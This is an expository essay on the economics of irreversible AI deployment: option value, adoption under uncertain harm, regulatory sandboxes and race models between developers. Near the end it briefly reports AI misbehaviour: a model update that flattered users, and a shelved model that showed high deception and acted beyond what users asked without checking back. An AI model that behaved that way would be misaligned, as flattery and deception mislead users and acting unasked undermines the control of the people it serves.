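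Let μ (mu) be the probability that the danger exists. If it does, there is a chance λ (lambda) each year that the disaster strikes. Every year without a disaster is mildly reassuring, and Bayesian updating gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent a year, so a disaster that is going to happen arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 8.4 per cent, and after 40 to 3.3 per cent. The learning is independent because μ falls at this rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

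Let N be what a sector would produce this year with the new technology and O what it would produce with the old one. After a disaster, the new technology does damage of d times N each year. The discount rate is ρ (rho), the old technology improves at a rate g and the new one at a faster rate G, and η (eta) is the probability that a sector cannot switch back. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should use it when

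N − O > μλη · [O/(ρ − g) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is the sector's gain this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that the disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The bracket is the present value of what the sector would then lose, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. Bernanke's rule for investors has the same form.

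Until a disaster strikes, any sector can return to the old technology, so the planner makes a new decision each year. The only risk is that a sector will be using the new technology when the disaster comes. If sectors could always switch back, even after a disaster, η would be zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 per cent and the old technology's growth at 2 per cent. The two technologies start out equally good, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster. The initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. They try growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 per cent for the new technology, based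 on a forecast of what AI and other automation could add to American growth. If no disaster occurs, the rule above gives the following path.

| Year | Probability that the danger exists | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
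| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 43 years at the lower growth rate and 59 at the higher one. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because each halving of μ more than doubles the highest potential excess damage at which a sector still adopts.

These dates are illustrative and depend heavily on λ. If a disaster would take 5 years on average to occur instead of 20, each year without one would be more reassuring, and full adoption would come after about 21 or 25 years. In the model, society also learns for almost two decades about a slow-growing technology that no sector is using. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. Their argument is plausible for a technology in limited use, but less so for one that nobody uses.

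### Why faster growth can slow adoption

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, at about year 9 instead of year 18, but from about year 22 onwards it should be used in fewer sectors than the slower-growing one. For example, if the old technology produces 100 a year in a sector where damage would be twice output, then in year 30 the new technology produces about 120 at the lower growth rate, a gain of 20. If a disaster trapped the sector, it would lose old output with a present value of 5,000 and suffer net damage of about 8,550. The chance of this in the coming year is about 0.13 per cent, so the expected loss is 18, which is less than the gain, and the sector should adopt.

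At the higher growth rate the new technology produces 172, so the gain is 72. But the damage now grows at 3.8 per cent a year and society discounts it at 4 per cent, so its present value hardly shrinks over time, and the net damage is about 85,800. The expected loss is 120, so the sector should wait.

The gain from adopting this year is one year's output, while the loss goes on for ever. Faster growth raises the loss much more than the gain. Delay also gives up a smaller share of a technology's value when the technology grows quickly, because most of that value lies far in the future. One year's output is 1.4 per cent of the total present value at 2.6 per cent growth, but only 0.2 per cent at 3.8 per cent growth.

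The result depends on the assumption that damage exceeds output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for more adoption.

### What firms would do

A firm that decides for itself will count only the damage it expects to bear. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that this private damage is the square root of the social damage, so a firm whose technology does damage worth four times its output counts only twice its output. Adoption is then complete after about 31 years instead of 43, or 40 instead of 59.

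A tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct this. A single tax rate for all sectors may not, because the firms that expect to bear the least damage themselves adopt first, and a single rate cannot change that order. Disinformation on social media, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt when they should be among the last.

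Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low social damage may adopt whenever they like and the government bars the rest until a fixed date. They prove that if firms ignore part of the damage in every sector, some policy of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone.

### Harm that appears only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, but leave this possibility to later research. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes it the central assumption. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses what share x of the economy adopts AI. Adoption brings a benefit b in each period, but with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm comes to light in the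 first period equals x, so the planner can learn about it then only by adopting AI.

This is the dependent learning that Freeman raised for wild land. Gans compares it with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without any adoption. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption from the level chosen by a planner who will learn nothing. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI on current information, because b is greater than μd.

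| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | More adoption | Less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| Learning in a laboratory | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The bottom right-hand cell contains the irreversibility effect described in 1974. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also belongs there, although only some of its sectors are unable to switch back.

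Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the discount factor D is 0.9, so that a gain of 1 in the second period is worth 0.9 today. A planner who will learn nothing adopts AI if the probability of harm is below 0.25. If adoption is reversible and the planner learns by use, adopting everywhere is worth

b − μd + D(1 − μ)b = 1.9 − 4.9μ

which is positive up to a probability of about 0.39. At a probability of 0.30, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 70 per cent chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining 1 in the second, which is worth 0.63 today. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign for a plus in this threshold, which would put it at 0.61, but the draft's own objective function gives 0.39.)

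If adoption is irreversible, adopting a share x is worth

(x + D)(b − μd) + Dμ(d − b)·x(1 − x)

The first term is the value of adopting x now and the rest later, whatever happens. The second is the gain from learning. It depends on x, the chance of discovering a harm, and on 1 − x, the part of the economy that the planner can still protect. The best share is therefore

x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2Dμ(d − b)]

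The planner should adopt AI everywhere at once if the probability of harm is no more than about 0.15. The best share to adopt falls to 69 per cent at a probability of 0.20 and 47 per cent at 0.26. Above about 0.286 it drops from 41 per cent to zero, because even the best rollout loses more than the planner can expect to gain from the information. It is therefore better never to start between 0.286 and 0.33, although the draft puts the limit at 0.33, the highest probability at which good news would still lead the planner to expand.

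The next table gives the best first-period share for several probabilities of harm. The laboratory is certain to find any harm.

| Probability of harm | No learning | By use, reversible | By use, irreversible | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.26 | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
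| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good laboratory is much better than learning by use when adoption is irreversible. At a probability of 0.20, waiting for the laboratory's results is worth 0.72, while the best rollout is worth 0.43. Even a laboratory with a 47 per cent chance of detecting the harm would do as well as that rollout.

Gans thinks laboratories work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in tests. Laboratories work less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from studying, but over a longer period it may give them new ways to learn. A short trial could miss the second effect and lead a regulator to delay something beneficial.

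*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary published by the journal *Economic Policy*, says there is no reason to delay adoption when only real use reveals harm. In the model, this is true only if adoption is reversible. If it is not, an optimistic planner should still hold back adoption in part of the economy. The abstract of the published article, Gans (2025), is more careful and says that reversibility strengthens the case for faster adoption.

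*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a newspaper-style commentary, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. In the model, however, the best policy is to adopt AI everywhere or, when adoption is irreversible, in at least 41 per cent of the economy, because the chance of finding a harm rises only in proportion to the scale of use. Small experiments make sense if the planner can learn most of what there is to learn from the first few users, as with the pilot project in the valley.

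Gans also considers how governments could make learning more useful. They could fund AI designs that the market neglects, so that users have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful. They could also prepare for harm, for example by spending more on cybersecurity. Such preparation reduces the damage d, which makes learning by use less harmful but also less valuable, because there is less damage to avoid. At a harm probability of 0.20 in the reversible case, halving d from 4 to 2 cuts the informational value of full adoption from 0.54 to 0.18.

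### Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, replace the single planner with a developer and a regulator. The developer bears only part of any harm to the public and thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does. Neither is lying or hiding evidence. As an example of such disagreement, they cite Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers such warnings overblown.

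Economists usually recommend making a firm pay for the harm it causes, but a fully liable firm may still develop when the planner would wait, if it thinks the bad outcome is less likely than the planner does. Suppose a company owns the valley, keeps all the gains and must pay for all the losses. If it agrees with the planner that the bad outcome has a 50 per cent chance, it will wait for the news, as the planner would. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent, developing now is worth 15 + 48 − 8 = 55 to the company and waiting is worth 48, so it will develop at once. The company will wait only if it puts the chance of the bad outcome above 37.5 per cent.

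The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works for the decision to release a finished product but not for the decision to test one. In the model, a developer can try an algorithm on a limited number of users, m, before releasing it to everyone. The probability that the test produces information is

(m/κ)^a

where κ (kappa) is the number of users needed to be certain of an answer, and a is between zero and one. The smaller a is, the more the first few users reveal.

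Suppose each user gains 1 per period and the regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the algorithm is harmful, in which case each user does damage of 4 to other people. An extra user in the first period then has an expected net cost of 1. Let the discount factor again be 0.9, and suppose that a is one half and that only a release to the whole population is certain to give an answer. Testing on a share s of the population costs s and has a probability √s of revealing the truth. The truth is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because half the time the algorithm turns out to be harmless and everyone can use it. The test is therefore worth

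0.45√s − s

which is highest when s is about 5 per cent. In Gans's model the chance of discovery would be s instead of √s, and no test would be worthwhile at this level of risk.

Now suppose the developer can charge users the full 1 and bears none of the harm, and the regulator taxes each test user at the expected damage of 2. The developer loses 1 on each test user, which matches the cost to society. But if it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the algorithm is harmless, it expects learning the truth to be worth 0.81 and will test on 16 per cent of the population. A tax of 2.8 would reduce the test to 5 per cent, but under that tax a developer who thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the algorithm is harmless would test on only about 2 per cent.

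The regulator would need a different tax for each belief, but it cannot observe developers' beliefs. Asking developers would not solve this, because a developer can lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast this with the model in Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), which has no private disagreements of this kind and in which taxes set in advance can achieve the best outcome.

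### Test first, approve later

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage policy solves the problem. If the risk looks low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the test to the best size, 5 per cent in the example, and then either approves the algorithm or orders the developer to withdraw it. Every developer in the model wants to sell to at least that many people, so all of them test on exactly 5 per cent, whatever they believe.

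The policy relies on no developer being more pessimistic than the regulator, because a limit can stop a developer from testing too much but cannot make it test more. The regulator must also correctly judge the risk and how much a test of a given size would reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so their proof does not show that a regulator's limit is right if those beliefs are wrong. They also note that a tax that took all the revenue of any developer who deviated from the best choice would have the same effect as a limit. Their result that taxes fail therefore applies to taxes that charge every user the same rate.

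Bankruptcy is another reason to act in advance. A developer that can lose no more than its revenue will ignore any damage above that amount, so the threat of paying later deters it less. The two-stage policy still works in this case.

Similar testing already exists in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes in 2015, in which firms try products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. (Acemoglu and Lensman use "sandbox" to mean letting low-risk sectors adopt freely, without testing.) Guerreiro and colleagues find the European Union's AI Act close to their policy because it bans some uses and provides sandboxes for testing. They say the United States relies more on liability after harm occurs, which works best when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risk.

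The two-stage policy assumes that the regulator can withdraw an algorithm after the test. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so testing has no value and the regulator should simply allow or forbid each algorithm. This is stricter than necessary if release is irreversible only for users who already have the algorithm, as in Gans's model. In the example above, a test on about 1.3 per cent of the population would then still be worthwhile, because the regulator could protect everyone else. The special case fits better when any release puts everyone at risk.

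### Claude Mythos as an example

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about the risks to society. Guerreiro and colleagues now cite Project Glasswing as precisely the kind of test that their model predicts. In April 2026, under this project, the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws in software.

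Anthropic gave a somewhat different reason for it in *Claude Project Glasswing*. The company wanted to give the people who defend important software a head start, and to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group of about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company announced that it would add about 150 organisations. It wrote that a general release would need stronger safeguards against misuse than any developer it knew of had yet built.

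A week later Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards pass requests on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reports that the guardrails barred using the public version in risky areas such as cybersecurity.

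A restricted release followed by a wider one resembles the model, but the test users differ in a way that affects what can be learned. In the model, they are ordinary members of the public, and their use shows how much harm a full release would do. Anthropic's partners were defenders it had selected, so their work showed how many flaws the AI system could find, but not how often other people would use it to attack.

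The partners were also repairing the flaws they found, which made a later release less dangerous even if nobody learned anything about the risk. Part of the benefit of waiting was therefore preparation, which quasi-option value does not include. Finally, the economic model allows two outcomes after an informative test, releasing the original AI model to everyone or withdrawing it. Anthropic instead changed the product, which gave it a better option than either.

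### Who learns and who decides

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reveals harm | The passage of time | Use, or laboratory research | A test on some of the users |
| What nobody can undo | Use in some sectors, after a disaster | All adoption, in one version | Nothing, in the main version |
| Who chooses first | A planner, or firms | A planner | A developer, within the regulator's limit |
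| Who acts on the news | The same planner or firms | The same planner | The regulator |

The first row accounts for most of Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman. As with wild land, this is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between harms. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model finds security flaws, but they may not be able to predict how a generation of students will respond to it. The two harms may therefore need different AI policies.

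None of the three models includes a rival that can act first, and in all of them information is shared as soon as it appears. A developer that learns of a harm from its own users might prefer not to disclose it. Guerreiro and colleagues rule this out by making the test results public.

The regulator in their model does not have to keep any promises, because it chooses the best policy afresh in each period. But its aims never change. In the example with a 50 per cent risk, suppose that after bad news the regulator withdraws the algorithm only with probability k, perhaps because the developer has gained political influence in the meantime. The truth is then worth

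0.9 × [0.5 − 1.5(1 − k)]

since releasing a harmful algorithm costs 3 more than it gains and half of all algorithms like this one are harmful. If k is 0.9, the best test covers only 2.5 per cent of the population instead of 5. If k is below two thirds, the regulator should not allow a test at all, because a harmful algorithm is then too likely to stay on the market once the test has found the harm.

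## Irreversible decisions when rivals can act first

The planner in the 1974 model can wait without risk of losing the valley because nobody else can develop it. If a rival has a probability r of taking it before the news arrives, waiting is worth only 30(1 − r), and the planner should develop at once if r is above about 17 per cent. Economists call it preemption when someone acts early to stop a rival from acting first.

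The rival's choice may in turn depend on the planner's. Suppose two companies can each develop the valley, and the first to do so keeps everything. If both try at the same moment, each has an even chance of getting it. If both wait for the news, each can expect 15, half of what waiting is worth to a sole planner. But if one develops while the other waits, the developer gets 25 and the other gets nothing. Each therefore develops immediately, whatever it expects the other to do, and together they get 25 instead of the 30 they could expect if both waited.

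Without the first-period gain, going first would be worth only 10, less than the 15 from waiting together. Each company would then wait if it expected the other to wait, and rush otherwise.

### When rivals rush and when both wait

In the working paper *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2000, published in 2002), Weeds studied two firms that want the same patent. Each can start a research project at a fixed cost that it cannot recover, and then has a constant chance of making the discovery. The patent's value follows the same kind of random path as in the trigger rule for investment.

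If projects succeeded almost immediately, the fear of preemption would eliminate the value of waiting. One firm would invest as soon as the patent was worth the cost of the project, which is the usual net-present-value rule. But if success takes time, the firm that starts first may still lose the patent. Its rival also has a reason to start sooner, because it could now lose the patent at any moment while it waits. Firms that foresee this may both hold back to avoid setting off a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish.

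Suppose the discount rate is 4 per cent, the patent's value is not expected to grow, and each project succeeds at a rate of 8 per cent a year. If the volatility of the patent's value is 20 per cent, a firm without a rival would start when the patent was worth 3 times the cost of a project. With two competing firms, one starts at 1.7 times the cost and the other at about 3.8. At a volatility of 40 per cent, a firm without a rival would wait until the patent was worth 5.6 times the cost, while two competing firms can both wait until it is worth 9.3 times, because the option to wait is valuable enough that neither wants to start a race. They may still rush, however, because a firm that expects its rival to move early will try to move first.

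Weeds also found that two cooperating firms would start one project earlier than this and add the other later. Rivalry can therefore lead firms to invest too late as well as too early.

### News that leaves both sides worse off

*Quasi-option value under strategic interactions* (Fujii and Ishikawa, 2012) applies quasi-option value to two players who each face an irreversible decision. It finds difficulties with the concept in this setting, and finds that the prospect of information can itself cause inefficiency.

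Suppose two neighbouring countries each have a valley that, if developed, would yield nothing in the first period and later either 30 or −40, with equal chances. Developing either valley also costs the neighbour 40, perhaps by polluting a shared river. Without news about the yield, neither country develops, because the average yield is −5. With news, each country develops if the report is good. Each then gains an average of 15 from its own valley but loses an average of 20 from its neighbour's development. The news therefore lowers each country's expected payoff from zero to −5, even though it is free and accurate.

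In this example, news strengthens the case for leaving the land wild, even though quasi-option value by the 1974 formula is −5. News lowers the value of developing now from −5 to −25, because the neighbour will act on it whether or not the land is developed. For a sole planner, news would not change the value of developing now. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, therefore redefined quasi-option value as how much expected information changes the surplus from conservation. Conserving beats developing by 5 without news and by 20 with it, so quasi-option value by their definition is 15.

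Fujii and Ishikawa also point out that a noisy signal may reduce the inefficiency. If reports about the two valleys were correct less than about 57 per cent of the time, neither country would develop even after a good report, and both would return to a payoff of zero. A regulator who tries to delay development directly may fail if the players have different information.

### A shared loss that does not slow the race

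Two recent models apply preemption to AI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system does what its developer intended and creates a prize V, of which the loser gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Going first is worth

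(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the rival go first is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of success is one half and the winner takes everything.

| Shared loss (D) | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of going first | Neither deploys |
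|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 40 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 | 0 |

With a shared loss of 100, deployment has a negative value even for the winner, but each player still deploys because losing 10 is better than losing 50. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 120 here, and from 20 to 1,020 when the shared loss is 1,000. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the range.

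Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first can expect peace to continue, which is worth zero in the model. It should therefore strike only if the prize is above 120 when the loss is 100, or above 1,020 when the loss is 1,000. Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

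### What the cancellation depends on

The shared loss cancels out however the players divide the prize, but they rush to deploy only if the winner gets most of it. If the loser received 40 per cent of the prize in the example, each player would get 20 minus the expected loss, and neither would gain by going first.

The shared loss cancels out only if the risk is the same whoever deploys. Suppose each player thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of success and its rival's only 50. The advantage of going first is then 60 if the shared loss is 100 and 150 if it is 1,000. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Because of it, the players who fear a catastrophe most may race hardest. A large shared loss can also favour waiting. If a player has a 50 per cent chance of success, and its rival would deploy later, after more safety research had raised the rival's chance to 60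 per cent, the player should let the rival go first whenever the shared loss is above 400.

Tan also assumes that the rival will deploy, comparing only going first with going second and leaving out the last column of the table, in which neither deploys. If a player thinks the rival has only a 90 per cent chance of deploying, waiting carries an expected loss of 0.45D instead of 0.5D. The player should then hold back if the shared loss is above 800. So a player who sees any real chance that the rival will hold back should do the same if the shared loss is large enough.

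Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side must expect the other to keep accelerating. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the shared loss exceeds the advantage of moving first.

### Firms that can see each other stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied why this is hard to arrange. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of one depends on the leading firm's progress and disappears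 once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the leading firm will always stop between two points.

- The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never got started. The last firm still developing has at least as much to gain from going on as that firm would, because in the model a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which further development raises a firm's own profit.

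- The upper bound is where a firm would stop even if it believed that its rival was about to stop and let it take the lead. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, having no reason to go on alone, will stop too. Neither therefore goes further.

In one of their examples, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profit at a rate of 80 per cent a year by pulling ahead. The rate of disaster starts at 20 per cent a year and rises by about half each year. The leading firm stops after 1.9 to 3.5 years. If the rate of disaster starts at 40 per cent instead, it stops sooner, after 0.9 to 1.7 years.

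Suppose a firm notices that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, disaster strikes after a year of development on average, so both firms would do best to stop immediately. Stopping together immediately would be worth 10 times current yearly profit to each firm, compared with 1.18 times if both race forever and 0.74 times for a firm that stops while its rival never does. If both firms are sure to act in their own interest, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15 years, and even then stopping at once is also an equilibrium.

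With faster detection, the firms always stop eventually, but they may overshoot the upper bound because each would like the other to stop first. As the delay gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

### Why better monitoring can hurt before it helps

Trust matters more than this example suggests. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever its rival does. In practice, this could be a firm that doesn't believe in the danger. The table shows what each plan is worth, as a multiple of current yearly profit, to a firm that thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

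| Average delay | Stop at an agreed time | Go on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, waiting for proof is so slow and dangerous that a rational firm prefers to stop at the agreed time if it expects a rational rival to do the same. Both firms stopping at that time is therefore an equilibrium, but so is endless racing.

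With a delay of one year, a player does better to keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. A rational rival reasons the same way, so neither stops at the agreed time. Stopping first is still worse than racing, and endless racing is the only equilibrium. Better monitoring has destroyed the agreement by reducing the loss from waiting for proof.

With a delay of six months, a rational rival would respond to a stop so quickly that stopping first is better than racing forever, so it is no longer certain that rational firms will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that, at this level of trust, faster monitoring starts to hurt when the average delay falls below about 2.3 years and starts to help when it falls below about 7 months.

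Monitoring helps only to a limited extent while trust is so low. With a delay of six months, the formula guarantees only that two rational firms have at most about a 90 per cent chance of racing for ever. If each firm instead saw an even chance that the other was rational, that limit would be below 1 per cent. No amount of monitoring can stop a rival that is the type that never stops.

### Whether danger can restrain a race

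Both models of the AI race include a disaster that hurts everyone. Tan finds that a larger disaster does not slow the race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that more danger shortens it. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how a rival responds. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so a player who holds back does not change the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with perfect monitoring, a firm that stops at the upper bound leads its rival to stop too, which ends the danger.

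Changing this assumption in either model gives the other's result. If the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model never stops, racing is worth 1.18 and stopping 0.74, so the firm keeps racing. Doubling the rate of disaster lowers these values to 0.54 and 0.43, but racing is still worth more. Conversely, if a player in Tan's example is sure that the rival will hold back as long as it does, both can get the zero in the last column of the table. Each should then hold back if the shared loss is above 80. Tan's conclusion that a larger catastrophe cannot deter a race therefore seems to hold only when restraint by one side has no effect on the other.

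Fudenberg and Koh describe another case in which firms keep developing despite the danger. If the risk persists after both firms have stopped, stopping only prevents it from growing. A firm should then stop when further development would raise its profit by no more than the yearly increase in the risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the risk. Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent, the risk rises by 2 percentage points a year and further development raises profit by 8 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the limit is 2/20, or 10 per cent, so the firm stops. At a risk of 30 per cent, the limit is 2/40, or 5 per cent, so the firm continues, because it has less expected future profit to protect.

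Unlike the single-planner models of AI adoption, neither model lets anyone learn how dangerous the technology is. Both show when a developer can keep the option to wait, but they do not measure the value of what the developer might learn by waiting.

### Changing the payoffs or the information

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways of changing them. The first is liability. A developer would deposit money before deployment and lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the liability should be 2D, twice the cost of the catastrophe, because a planner acting for both players would count that cost once for each. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller liability would still help.

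The problem may be less severe than that figure suggests. In the example, a developer gains 40 by going first, so any penalty with an expected cost above 40 removes the advantage, whether the shared loss is 100 or 1,000. The regulator needs the full 2D only if it wants one rule that works for every size of prize. But the prize may be enormous, and Tan doubts that any deposit would deter a country that expects to lose its independence if it comes second.

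The other proposal is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to pass on part of its gains. For the rivals to match the planner's decision for every size of prize, the loser would have to receive about 45 per cent of the prize if the shared loss is 100, and nearly 50 per cent if it is 1,000. A promise to share is useful only if the loser believes a winner with overwhelming power would keep it.

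Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from deployment. Near the end, however, a player who sees that its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing. Fudenberg and Koh's results give another reason not to rely on monitoring alone, since a firm may use it to avoid being the first to stop. Their analysis supports making stops visible very quickly and giving each firm grounds to believe that the other would respond.

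Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can never restart once they stop, and their upper bound relies on this. They expect that if firms could restart, threats to do so could keep a race going beyond that bound, but could also support an agreement to stop well before it.

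## Whether the environmental result carries over to AI deployment

Arrow and Fisher's theorem applies to an AI release only if the release is hard to undo, useful information arrives while the developer waits, someone acts on that information, and no rival releases first. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that each condition holds for some releases but not for others. People have used the same reasoning to argue for slowing AI deployment and, because laws are also hard to undo, for postponing AI regulation.

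### Which releases a developer can take back

Many AI models run only on their developer's computers, so the developer can change or withdraw them at any time. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users excessively. It restored the earlier version within days.

If the planner could restore the land at no cost, developing the valley now would be worth 45, compared with 30 for waiting. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that can fully reverse a release has no reason to delay it just to learn more.

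But withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. A criminal who has used it to break into a hospital's computers keeps the stolen records. In the valley example, suppose a share z of the loss of 40 becomes permanent before the planner can restore the land. Developing now is then worth 45 − 20z, which is more than 30 only if z is below 0.75. If the possible loss were 400, z would have to be below 0.075. So even a hosted release can be effectively irreversible if the possible harm is severe and happens quickly.

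Published weights are a clearer case. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model elsewhere and often train away its safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and cannot recall the copies. A developer can keep its options open longer by hosting a model first and publishing the weights only after seeing how people use it.

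Users can also come to depend on a model, which makes it harder to withdraw even when its developer is technically able to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers. Tewari (2026) points out in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* that businesses build data pipelines, interfaces and controls around a particular model, which makes it costly to replace. Both kinds of dependence make deployment harder to reverse, as the restoration cost does in the valley example, where waiting becomes the better choice once restoration costs more than 30.

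*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) makes a related distinction between cheap, reversible "patches" to an AI product and rarer, costlier "pivots", such as a new base model. Buhai is concerned with the firm's cost of reversing a change, but a patch the firm can easily reverse may still do lasting harm to others.

A company's own use of an AI model may be more dangerous than its public release. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, Anthropic judges that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own use. A company that delays a release but keeps using the model internally therefore avoids only part of the risk.

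### What developers learn before release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI learned of these problems while it could still cancel the release, and what it learned changed its decision, as the 1974 model describes.

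Testing before release does not reveal every problem. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, but recognised the problem only after the public began using it. This was dependent learning, as in Gans's model of AI adoption, because the information came from use. Waiting longer would not have helped unless OpenAI had also changed its tests.

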